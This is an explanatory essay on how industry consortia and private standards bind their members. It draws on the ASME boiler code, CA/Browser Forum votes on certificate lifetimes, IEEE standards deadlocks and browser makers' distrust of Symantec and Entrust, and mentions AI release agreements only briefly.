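# How industry consortia and private standards constrain what their members deploy

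## What private standards are and when they bind

A private standard is a technical or conduct rule that a non-government body writes and that firms adopt by choice, by contract or under market pressure. Engineering societies publish such rules for boilers, trade associations for handling chemicals, and network operators for routing Internet traffic. Almost all of these standards are formally voluntary. In practice, companies must meet a few of them to sell their products, while many others have no effect on what companies do.

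Governments rely heavily on private standards. Under Circular A-119, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2020), US federal agencies must use outside bodies' standards in their purchasing and regulation instead of their own, unless the outside standards would be illegal or impractical to use. The circular defines a standard as rules or characteristics "for products or related processes and production methods", together with definitions, measurements, test methods and labels. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and codes of ethics. A broader definition that includes them is more useful for studying how industries restrain themselves, because many of their attempts took the form of a conduct code.

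### Who writes the rules

Firms that want common rules often form a consortium, an organisation with membership rules that writes standards or coordinates its members' conduct. There is no sharp line between consortia and several other kinds of body. It matters who joins, what the members promise and what consequences they face if they break a promise.

The members of a technical standards body are often individual engineers, and they promise very little. At the time of the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had over 90,000 members and more than 400 codes and standards. The Court called the codes "only advisory" and noted that volunteers from industry and government did much of the work. A manufacturer that ignores a code breaks no promise to ASME, and ASME states in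 its standards that it does not "approve" or "certify" any item. Such bodies do take procedure seriously. The U.S. Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reserves the term "voluntary consensus standards body" for organisations with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

US law gives some antitrust protection to bodies that meet the same criteria, so groups have a reason to claim the label. Contreras (2019) describes a suit by NSS, a testing company, against an industry group that writes standards for anti-malware testing. The group claimed the protection, but the Department of Justice argued that whether it qualified for the label was an open question of fact.

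A trade association's members are companies, usually from one industry. They pay dues, often to support lobbying, and may have to sign a code of conduct. The association's sanctions (the costs it imposes on a member for breaking a rule, such as a fine, publicity, suspension or loss of access) tend to be weak. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), point out that antitrust law often forbids a central industry body from controlling and punishing its members. A member that objects to its punishment can also resign. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* describes programmes in which free riding may lead firms to leave and eventually cause the whole arrangement to collapse.

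An operator forum is a consortium of firms that run connected systems, such as power grids or Internet networks, where one member's failure can harm the others. One example is MANRS, an Internet routing security scheme. Networks that join promise to carry out a list of compulsory actions, the first of which is to prevent the spread of incorrect routing information. MANRS's *Network Operator Actions* provides for an auditing officer to check networks when they apply and after they join. A network that fails to carry out these actions mainly risks losing its recognition as a participant.

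A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the one for US brokerage firms, and its *Key Statistics* describes it as responsible under federal law for supervising them. According to a law firm's count reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026), FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025 and imposed $154 million in fines, restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits). It can also end a firm's business by expelling it, and FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* include a case in which it expelled a member firm and barred the cofounders.

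### Building, testing, deploying

Private rules also differ in what they cover. Some govern how a product must be built. ASME's boiler code, for example, requires every heating boiler to have an automatic device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. OMB distinguishes prescriptive rules, which specify materials or a design, from performance rules, which specify the result and leave the method to the maker. Other rules govern how a product must be tested. ASME had a code for testing steam boilers in 1884, three decades before it had one for building them. Meeting a standard's requirements is called conformance, and a firm may show it by a test, an audit or its own declaration.

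A third kind of rule governs deployment, meaning whether, when and for whom a firm ships a product, switches on a system or releases a model. Such rules are scarce. OMB's long definition covers dimensions, materials, performance, test methods, packaging and labels, but not whether or when a finished product may go on sale. This evidence is only suggestive, since OMB was writing for agencies that buy and regulate things, but the costs of deployment rules also suggest they would be rare. A construction rule adds parts or labour to each unit but doesn't limit how many the firm can sell. A testing rule adds a fee and a delay. A deployment rule can eliminate all income from a product the firm has already paid to develop, while an outsider, a firm in the same market that has not joined the agreement, can take its customers. Competitors who agree to hold products back also risk antitrust scrutiny.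 A closed release agreement, in which a limited group of AI developers sets the conditions under which any of them may release a model, would be a deployment rule, the most expensive of the three kinds.

But a construction rule works as a deployment rule once a gatekeeper rejects whatever fails it. A gatekeeper controls something firms need to reach their market and can withhold it from firms that break the rule. Browser makers are gatekeepers for the companies that issue security certificates for websites, because a certificate that browsers reject is nearly worthless.

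### Why firms join

The simplest reason to follow a private standard is compatibility. A plug that fits no socket sells badly, so a manufacturer benefits from using the common design even if no one checks. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Public Role for the Private Sector* lists easier international exchange and the industry's reputation among the purposes of industry standards.

Reputation is a less reliable motive. Customers who cannot inspect a factory may take membership as a sign of quality, which is worth most to a firm whose factory would fail inspection. A lenient scheme therefore tends to attract the worst performers, a problem known as adverse selection.

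Companies are also exposed to one another's accidents. Barnett and King cite one study which found that a single company's drug recall cut the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1 percent, and another that put the over-the-counter drug industry's losses after the deadly Tylenol tampering at $4.06 billion. Their own work on the US chemical industry found that one firm's accident did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. They concede that the share-price studies do not isolate why rivals suffer. Executives seem to have acted on the shared risk without needing that explanation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators founded a body through which they inspect one another's plants. Its first chairman explained that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

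Firms also join to forestall regulation, which tends to burden careful and careless companies alike. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The government could not establish which companies had filled the dumps, so it charged a fee to all chemical producers. Companies that expect a similar law have a reason to act first and write a rule they can accept.

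The problem with the last two motives is that a safer industry reputation or a shelved bill helps every firm in the market, including those that spent nothing on it. Economists long thought this would prevent such schemes from ever starting, but Barnett and King counter with the fieldwork of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests and water supplies. She found that users could protect a shared resource when they were able to negotiate common rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed.

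### The compliance condition

Joining is one decision and obeying is another. For a firm that cares only about money, the compliance condition sets out when it will keep a rule:

G ≤ p × (S + V)

G is the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of detection, S the penalty, and V the value of the membership or market access that the firm would lose. The right-hand side is the expected loss from breaking the rule. When G is larger than this loss, the firm can expect to gain by breaking the rule. When G is zero or negative, as with a standard for the shape of a plug, no enforcement is needed.

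In an invented example, a trade association requires pressure cookers to have a second safety valve. Leaving out the valve saves one manufacturer $200,000 a year. The association's spot checks catch one cheat in four, and a firm that is caught pays a $100,000 fine and loses the association's mark. If shoppers ignore the mark, its value to the firm, V, is zero, and the expected loss from cheating is 0.25 × $100,000, or $25,000. The firm cheats, and would even if detection were certain, because the fine is only half the gain. Now suppose the big retailers decide to stock only cookers with the mark, and the firm earns $1.5 million a year through them. The expected loss rises to 0.25 × ($100,000 + $1,500,000), or $400,000, so the firm fits the valve even though the association has changed nothing. Without the retailers' decision, the association would have had to raise the fine to $800,000 just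 to make the expected loss equal the savings.

If the valve rule were replaced with one that kept a new model off the same retailers' shelves over the holidays, at a cost of $900,000 in profit, detection would have to be at least 56 percent likely for the rule to bind. A breach of a deployment rule is easy to spot when the forbidden cooker is in a shop window, but a quiet sale to a few customers is harder to catch.

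For a purely voluntary body, S + V overstates the deterrent. A member that can resign without paying the fine loses only V, so raising the fine above V adds no deterrence unless a contract or statute lets the body collect it.

The condition is also incomplete. Managers and engineers keep some rules because they think them right, or because they would be ashamed to break them in front of colleagues in the trade. The law may add penalties. G also depends on what rivals do. The first firm to break a rule may take many sales from firms that still follow it. The last firm to follow it pays for something none of its rivals provide. V falls too once membership no longer means much.

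MANRS gives some idea of how widely members follow a rule out of loyalty or because compliance is easy. *Mind Your MANRS*, the first independent measurement of the scheme, found that in May 2022 over 83 percent of member networks met the requirement to filter out invalid routes and over 95 percent met the requirement to register routing information. These rates are high for a scheme in which members risk little beyond their reputation. Members were also more likely than non-members to follow the recommended practices, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference membership caused, because networks that already filtered their routes would have found it easy to join.

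### The ASME boiler code

Steam boiler standards are an early case of private rules that became compulsory. Boilers exploded often in nineteenth-century America; ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions in 1880, the year ASME was founded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), which opened in 1866, wrote some of the first widely used rules. HSB says its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design, but Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the standards to 1888 and their adoption by the boiler manufacturers' association to 1889.

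Voluntary specifications did not end the explosions. In *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, Cook, a California safety engineer, reports 300 to 400 violent explosions a year in the early 1900s and 400 to 500 deaths from boiler accidents. In 1905 a boiler destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded by creating a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its requirements in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Ohio, Michigan and others wrote their own codes. Each of these states prohibited the use of boilers that didn't meet its requirements, and manufacturers found it difficult and expensive to satisfy them all. Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen one boiler with twenty-two stamps.

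ASME formed its boiler code committee in 1911. Brennan lists two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors among its members. According to ASME, the first edition of the code came out in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. It was not binding by itself. California made it part of the state's safety orders from January 1917, printing it in full and changing only what applied to boilers already in place. Boilers inspected by an insurance company did not need a state inspection, and the state issued certificates of competency to the insurers' inspectors.

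Western boiler makers had worried that the code would make them lose their market to eastern firms. Cook reports that the leading Californian maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten years before, and at 30 percent lower cost. He does not compare this with other states, and the First World War may account for some of the demand.

In 1919 chief inspectors from several states and cities formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. One of its early leaders, C.O. Myers, described it as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". The code's rules for power boilers were law in 42 states, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (1970), an antitrust complaint about the stamp that approved manufacturers pressed into inspected boilers. The government's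 lawyers alleged that officials and industrial buyers relied on the stamp, that many large purchasers required it in their bid specifications, and that ASME refused it to every manufacturer outside the United States and Canada, including capable ones. The parties settled by consent, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Judgment* contains no admission. In 1982 the Supreme Court counted 46 states that had adopted the code, and remarked that a product that cannot satisfy the applicable ASME code is "at a great disadvantage in the marketplace".

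When a state adopted the code, the saving from a thinner plate or a cheaper seam had no reason to fall, but the other side of the compliance condition grew. V went from the goodwill of some customers to the whole market of each adopting state, and p rose steeply, because an inspector from the state or the insurer examined the boiler and could see at a glance whether it had a stamp. Some legislators went further and tied their rules to the engineers' future decisions. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957), a bill, directed the state's board to follow the code "as nearly as practicable", along with the amendments and interpretations that the society's council approved.

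## How members vote on rules, and what happens when they deadlock

Maine's bill gave a committee of engineers part of the state's rule-making. When a committee has that much influence, it matters who votes and how many votes a rule needs.

Some bodies give the vote to individuals. In the working groups of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the technical standards behind Wi-Fi, engineers earn a vote by attending meetings, so a company that sends ten engineers can end up with ten votes. Courts have ruled on cases in which companies packed such meetings. Other bodies give each company one vote. Some also sort the companies into classes and count each class separately, so that a large group of sellers can't outvote a handful of buyers.

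Many bodies require more than a simple majority to adopt a rule. This makes sense for a voluntary body, because if 51 percent of the members adopt a rule that the other 49 percent dislike, nearly half the industry may ignore it. But a supermajority requirement also gives a minority a veto. If a rule needs two-thirds of the votes, just over a third can block it. The firms that a restriction would hurt most have the strongest reason to join the blocking minority, and they don't have to agree on an alternative, because the old rule stays in force when a vote fails. Bodies that work by consensus try to settle objections before voting, which gives objectors some influence even without enough votes to block a rule.

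A failed vote determines only what the body's own text will say. Members can still act outside the body, and a veto has little effect if one of them can impose the rule that way.

### Issuers and browser makers

A website certificate is a file that ties a site's domain name to its encryption key. A certificate issuer checks that the applicant controls the domain, then signs the certificate. Each browser relies on a list of trusted issuers, called a root store, and warns users away from sites whose certificates come from any other issuer. The CA/Browser Forum, a consortium of issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime of certificates in its Baseline Requirements.

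The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* describe the Forum as a group without corporate status that "has no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Any voting member can propose a ballot if two other members endorse it. At least seven days of discussion follow, then seven days of voting on a public mailing list, with one vote per organisation. To pass, a ballot needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and 50 percent plus one of the votes cast by browser makers (officially "Certificate Consumers", a class that includes makers of other software that uses certificates). Abstentions don't count towards either threshold, but they count towards the quorum, which is more than half of the active members.

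Counting the browser makers' votes separately protects this small group, but it also gives each browser maker a lot of power when turnout is low. Apple and Mozilla were the only browser makers to vote on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), so either could have defeated it by voting no.

### The dispute over certificate lifetimes

In February 2017 Google proposed to cut the maximum lifetime of most certificates from 39 months to 398 days, a year plus about a month for renewal. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), 24 issuers voted no and only Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, voted yes. The browser makers split two to two, with Apple abstaining, so the proposal failed among both issuers and browser makers.

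The issuers already suspected that their votes might not matter. Alden (2017), writing for the issuer Comodo in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, asked whether Google would impose the limit in its Chrome browser regardless of the result. Google did not, and within weeks another issuer, Entrust Datacard, proposed a maximum of 825 days, endorsed by three others. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) records no votes against the proposal in either class. The issuers had used their veto to replace Google's rule with one they would accept, though it was still much stricter than the old one.

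Google tried again in 2019 with ballot SC22, which Apple and Let's Encrypt endorsed. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) explains that a mistake could persist for about four and a half years, because an issuer could rely on a domain check up to 825 days old to issue a certificate valid for another 825. Domains also change hands while their old certificates remain valid. In theory an issuer can revoke a bad certificate early, but the ballot's sponsors considered the systems that inform browsers of revocations unworkable at the scale of the Internet.

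The issuers replied with surveys of their customers. *Ballot SC22* (Bailey 2019), which explains Entrust Datacard's no vote, combines polls by three issuers. Of the 3,850 responses, 82 percent opposed the ballot. At DigiCert and Entrust Datacard, at least 70 percent of respondents used no automation, so many of them presumably replaced certificates by hand and would have had to do it about twice as often. The issuers ran these polls themselves, among customers who chose to answer, and measured inconvenience rather than risk. But Bailey also complained that the sponsors had offered no comprehensive security analysis of their own, and he wanted a committee of browser makers, issuers and website owners to agree on measures first.

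Apple drew the opposite conclusion from the same surveys. Writing for the company in *Ballot SC22*, Spann (2019) said the responses made it clear that website operators were neither able nor willing to fix major security problems promptly, and that Apple's users suffered as a result. He presented a one-year limit as a compromise with operators who could not or would not automate.

All seven browser makers voted yes. The issuers voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstentions, so the ballot had 35 percent of the issuers' votes where it needed 67. (A line on the Forum's results page says that the issuers met the threshold, which is a mistake.)

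### Apple acts alone

Five months later, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Apple's representative announced that the company would enforce the 398-day limit itself, as a condition for a place in its root store. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record his answers to issuers' practical questions about how and when the limit would take effect. It would apply to public certificates that started on or after 1 September 2020, and older ones would keep working. Google's representative said his company supported the move.

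Members were slow to understand the penalty for issuing longer certificates. Dean Coclin of DigiCert drafted a reply to an outside enquirer saying that Apple's products would reject these certificates but that the issuer would face no further consequences. Other members corrected him. Coclin (2020), in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, then explained to the public list that Apple would treat such a certificate as a policy violation and could remove the issuer from its root store. Browser makers have done this to large issuers, including Symantec and Entrust. Apple's published notice covered only the technical side, and in May Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, was still asking the company to put the penalty in writing.

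Apple changed every quantity in the compliance condition at once. A two-year certificate had been worth selling because it saved the customer a renewal. One that fails on every iPhone is worth very little, so most of G, the gain from breaking the rule, disappeared. Detection was almost certain, because Apple's software reads the start and end dates on each certificate it meets. And an issuer that Apple removed would lose much more than its sales of two-year certificates. Apple didn't need to dominate the market for this to work. In *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, the security researcher Helme put the Safari browser's share at around 18 percent and judged that sufficient, and few websites can accept losing almost a fifth of their visitors.

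It also helped Apple that the rule restrained other companies by limiting what issuers could sell. The main risk to Apple's own business was that some users would see error pages and blame the browser. A member that wants to restrain its direct competitors usually has no such power over them.

SC22 would have taken effect in April 2020, so the issuers' veto in 2019 delayed the limit by only five months. Google's first proposal would have started the limit in August 2017, so the issuers held it off for three years in all, but for most of that time no browser maker tried to impose it alone. The issuers could delay the rule for as long as the browser makers chose to respect the vote.

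### The Forum adopts what it had rejected

In July 2020 Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) announced the same limit for its own root store. The Forum was by then voting on SC31, a package from Google that copied the browser makers' separate requirements into the Baseline Requirements. The rules would apply whether or not the ballot passed, but the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) gives two reasons for putting them in the common text. An issuer that wants every browser to accept its certificates must satisfy the strictest policy on each point, and it was hard to work out the combined requirements. The browser makers also needed the change because independent audits of issuers did not normally cover requirements outside the common text.

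The issuers approved SC31 by 15 votes to 4. Seven of the 15, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted against SC22 ten months earlier, as had all four opponents. The seven may not have changed their minds about certificate lifetimes. SC31 contained many other changes, and voting it down would not have brought back the two-year certificate. Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, voted yes for HARICA, a Greek issuer, while calling the 398-day limit controversial and insisting that the Forum still worked by industry consensus.

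The limit came into force on 1 September, and GoDaddy broke it despite having voted for it. In *GoDaddy*, a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Sleevi pointed to certificates that exceeded the maximum. The tracker lists a GoDaddy staff member as responsible for the case. Voting for a rule evidently didn't guarantee that a member would follow it, but anyone who looked at the certificates could see the breach.

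Apple went back to the Forum for the next reduction, and its April 2025 ballot, SC-081v3, lowers the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days in stages. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reports that 25 issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained, while all four browser makers that took part voted in favour. Six issuers that had opposed SC22 voted yes this time, and three others abstained. Sectigo, which had voted against the 2017 proposal as Comodo, was one of the endorsers.

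PKI Solutions' *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025) reproduces the schedule:

| Start date of certificate | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By 2029 issuers will also have to recheck a domain if their last check is more than 10 days old. The ballot took effect on 16 May 2025, after a review period in which no member gave notice that it was withholding a patent (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*). Issuers have started to comply. In an updated version of its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, SSL.com states that it has issued 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026.

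It is hard to say why a 47-day limit met no opposition when a 398-day limit had met so much. The sponsors argued, reasonably, that existing rules already required issuers to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, so a site ought to be able to replace its certificate within a day. They also gave far more notice. SC22 would have taken effect seven months after the vote, while the new schedule allowed eleven months before the first step and almost four years before the last, with room to change course. Automation may also have spread. But every issuer knew by then that Apple could impose a limit without them, which made a no vote nearly pointless and a negotiated timetable valuable. The tallies fit both explanations, and both are probably partly right.

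### The ultra-wideband deadlock

Ultra-wideband radio spreads a weak signal over a very wide range of frequencies and can carry data quickly across a few metres, for instance from a camera to a computer. US regulators authorised it in 2002, and an IEEE task group, 802.15.3a, set out to write a standard for it. The group narrowed a long list of proposals to two. Intel, Texas Instruments and their allies wanted to divide the spectrum into several bands and send data over many closely spaced carriers in each. Motorola's chip business, which later became a separate company, Freescale, backed a design that sent very short pulses across a much wider band.

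A design needed 75 percent of the votes to pass, and each camp had enough votes to block the other's design but not enough to pass its own. A compromise would have forced at least one camp to redesign chips it had already spent years on, and repeated votes didn't break the deadlock. In January 2006 the members voted to give up, and the IEEE dissolved the group.

Both camps carried on despite the deadlock. Intel's side had already published its specification through another standards body, Ecma International, and Freescale pursued its own version. Neither company needed anything from the other to sell chips. The IEEE could withhold only its name and a common design. Without a common design, buyers faced two kinds of device that could not communicate with each other. Neither kind became common for moving data. The split may have put buyers off, but Wi-Fi was also getting faster and competed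 for many of the same uses.

### Wi-Fi products built to a draft

The engineers who wrote 802.11n, a version of Wi-Fi that used several antennas to increase its speed, began with rival proposals, which they merged in early 2006. The first full draft then failed its ballot, which required 75 percent approval, and the IEEE did not ratify the standard until September 2009.

Manufacturers did not wait for the IEEE to finish the standard. From 2006 they sold routers labelled "draft n", and customers took the risk that these would not work properly with other makers' equipment or with the final standard. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association that owns the Wi-Fi trademark and certifies that products work together, could have withheld certification until the IEEE finished. Instead, in June 2007 it began to certify products built to the second draft.

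The Alliance was in a weaker position than Apple. Routers without the logo still worked and shops still stocked them, so refusing to certify the draft would probably have left more incompatible products on the shelves and harmed Wi-Fi's reputation somewhat. The Alliance's members were also the companies selling the routers. Once it had certified the draft, any engineer who wanted to make a major change had to consider the equipment already in people's homes, and the final standard remained compatible with it. Products continued to reach the market while slow ballots delayed the final text until more than two years after certification began.

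In all these disputes, a failed vote left members free to sell. If a consortium instead required a vote to approve each launch, a deadlock would block the product. The consortium would still need someone with the power to refuse a product that a member launched without a vote.

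## Browser makers that refuse non-compliant certificate issuers

The CA/Browser Forum writes the Baseline Requirements for companies that issue website certificates, but it can't punish an issuer that breaks them. Browser makers can change their software to reject that issuer's certificates, which leaves it with little to sell. Google and Mozilla decided to stop accepting certificates from Symantec in 2017 and Entrust in 2024, and both issuers later sold their public certificate businesses to competitors.

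### What a certificate does

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser has to verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It checks that the name on the site's certificate matches the address and that the certificate is current. Then it checks the signature of the issuer (also called a certificate authority, or CA). An issuer normally signs its customers' certificates with an intermediate certificate, which it has signed with a closely guarded root certificate. If this chain of signatures leads to a root in the browser's list of trusted issuers, the page loads.

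The website's owner pays for the certificate, but other people bear the risk. Any issuer on the list can sign a certificate for any domain, even if the domain's owner isn't a customer. A criminal who obtains a false certificate for a bank from the most careless issuer can impersonate the bank, even if the bank bought its own certificate from the most careful one. So a browser maker can't rely on an issuer's customers to judge whether its work is good enough.

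According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Chrome keeps trusting an issuer only if its certificates bring users more value than risk. Breaking the Baseline Requirements counts against an issuer, as does poorly explaining how the violation happened.

### From a public log to a cut-off date

A false certificate used to be hard to find, because only the people it deceived were likely to come across it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, has made false certificates much easier to find. An issuer submits each certificate to a log, often in a near-final form called a precertificate. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the browser can require as proof that the certificate was logged. The logs are append-only, so an operator can't quietly delete an entry. Anyone can search them, and a company can monitor them for certificates issued in its name.

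Outsiders who find a suspicious certificate usually raise it on a public mailing list or on Mozilla's bug tracker. The issuer must then publish an incident report that explains what went wrong, how many certificates were affected and what the company will change. It must also revoke the bad certificates, in most cases within five days. Browser makers, security researchers and rival issuers read the report and ask questions. Most cases end there, but if the issuer keeps breaking its promises, a browser maker can announce a date after which it will no longer accept the company's new certificates.

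### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec was a security company that had bought several of the oldest certificate issuers, including Thawte. In September 2015 Google learnt that Thawte had produced a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which requires the issuer to also check the legal identity of the website's owner. SecurityWeek reported that the precertificate appeared in public logs, where Chrome had required new EV certificates to be recorded since the start of that year.

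Symantec explained that its staff had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) wrote that Google had found several more using Certificate Transparency logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec then reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google demanded an outside audit and an explanation of why Symantec had missed these certificates. It also required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016.

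Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of Symantec's failures, dates the company's practice of issuing test certificates back to 2009. The Baseline Requirements allowed test certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014. Symantec fired three employees and attributed most of the violations to its failure to stop issuing these certificates when the rule changed.

The second investigation began in January 2017, when a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to more questionable certificates. CrossCert, a Korean company, had issued them as one of four partners that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates under its name. Investigators confirmed 127 wrongly issued certificates, some for domains that neither company controlled and others with "test" or a string of numbers in place of the owner's details. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's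 system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides.

Symantec said it had relied on outside auditors to supervise the partners. But CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, another partner had used an unlicensed auditor, and a third had never been audited against the Baseline Requirements. Symantec shut down the partner programme, a response that Mozilla's page calls "swift and comprehensive", but declined to revoke all the partners' certificates.

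Mozilla eventually listed about fifteen issues that it considered confirmed, which varied greatly in seriousness. One was a fault in how Symantec read email addresses, which Mozilla did not think severe and Symantec fixed within a week. In another, Symantec had let the bank UniCredit run its own issuer for years without proper audits, and UniCredit issued a certificate after Symantec had told it to stop. The list also contains evidence against the browser makers. Symantec's audit reports for 2015 disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that the company had failed to review its system logs, and Mozilla admits that it did not object when it received them.

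In March 2017 Google proposed its first sanctions. Over six releases, Chrome would reduce the period for which it accepted Symantec's certificates from 33 months to nine, and it would stop displaying the company's EV status for at least a year. Google wrote that the number of wrongly issued certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called this untrue, and iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures* quotes an executive who insisted the figure was 127. The company also said that the certificates had harmed no consumers and that Google had singled it out, according to TechCentral.ie.

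The two numbers measure different things. According to Mozilla's page, CrossCert issued more than 10,000 certificates and the other partners more than 20,000, so Google's figure is roughly the total for all four. Google's wording went further than its evidence, because nobody had shown that all of these certificates were improperly issued. But Symantec could not show that they had been issued properly, since the only records of many of the checks came from the partners whose work was in doubt.

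Google's engineers met Symantec's leaders several times in April. Sleevi (2017) recounts in *Google's past discussions with Symantec* that the engineers explained why a clean audit would not settle the matter, since a company can limit an audit to activities it knows will pass. They also proposed a gentler route, in which an independent issuer that browsers already trusted would do all the checking and signing while Symantec kept its customers and handled sales.

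Symantec accepted the idea but objected to the timetable, citing its size. According to TechTarget's *Symantec certificate authority aims for more delays on browser trust*, the company said that no competitor could match its scale, that the software work alone would take 14 weeks, and that it would have to recheck more than 200,000 organisations.

Google announced its final dates in July, and its *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out the reasons. Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at these organisations. Because of this and the 2015 incident, Google had lost confidence in Symantec. Chrome would first reject certificates issued before 1 June 2016, in the release due around 17 April 2018, and then all others from Symantec's old systems around 23 October 2018.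 Logging had become compulsory on 1 June 2016, so outsiders could inspect everything Symantec had issued since then, but not everything it had issued earlier.

Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a smaller rival. DigiCert and Symantec's *DigiCert Completes Acquisition of Symantec’s Website Security and Related PKI Solutions* (2017) gives the price as $950 million in cash and about 30 percent of DigiCert's shares. DigiCert took over checking applicants and issuing certificates, and promised to replace the affected certificates free of charge.

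### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's failings were less dramatic, and many came from how it handled its first mistake. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, its chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), wrote that the company had misread the Forum's requirements and issued non-compliant certificates. Its attempt to fix this produced more faulty certificates, though he described these later errors as unrelated to security. The rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days, but it gave customers extra time.

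Issuers have a commercial reason to avoid revoking certificates. Revocation forces the customer to install a new certificate at short notice, often because of an error that the customer neither made nor noticed. In 2017, Google cited DigiCert and GoDaddy to Symantec as examples of issuers that dealt with their mistakes fully even when doing so disrupted their customers.

Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, announced Google's decision on 27 June. He listed nine kinds of failing, with 36 links to examples. Entrust had repeatedly broken the Baseline Requirements, in some cases knowingly. Its incident reports had been late and incomplete, and it had neither identified the causes of its errors nor kept its promises to improve. Google traced the pattern back more than six years. Entrust had already submitted two reports on its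 plans, but Google found no significant difference between those plans and commitments Entrust had failed to keep.

Mozilla reached the same conclusion a month later. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) compared Entrust's new commitments with those it made after similar incidents in 2020 and judged them "not meaningfully different". Wilkinson conceded that the earlier promises could have helped prevent the new incidents if Entrust had fully carried them out.

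Chrome's cut-off for new Entrust certificates was originally 31 October 2024, but Google moved it to 11 November to match a major release. Firefox's was 30 November. Certificates issued by those dates would keep working until they expired.

Entrust said it was disappointed and listed the changes it had made to its compliance team and procedures. To keep its customers, it arranged to sell certificates that another issuer, SSL.com, would sign. Entrust could vet the applicants, but SSL.com would check the domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and answer to Mozilla for any mistakes. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

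### Why distrust comes in stages

Google could have rejected every Symantec certificate at once, but this would have put warnings on a large part of the web, because Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of the certificates valid in January 2015. Google gave several reasons to move gradually in its March 2017 proposal. Site owners would have to buy replacements without time to compare issuers. Some needed Symantec in particular, because old devices recognised its long-established roots but not those of newer competitors. Visitors who saw warnings on many legitimate sites would also learn to ignore them, even when the warnings were about real impostors.

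In its final decision on Symantec, Google rejected a December release and two early in the new year because many firms freeze changes to their websites around the holidays. Markham (2017) forwarded the decision to Mozilla's mailing list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*.

Many website owners still missed the deadlines. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned them in April that sites with old certificates would stop working. Mozilla had planned to reject all remaining Symantec certificates in October 2018 but postponed this after learning that well over 1 percent of the top million websites still used them, SecurityWeek reported. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* suggests that the owners either hadn't heard about the change, despite DigiCert's efforts to reach them, or were waiting until the last moment to replace their certificates.

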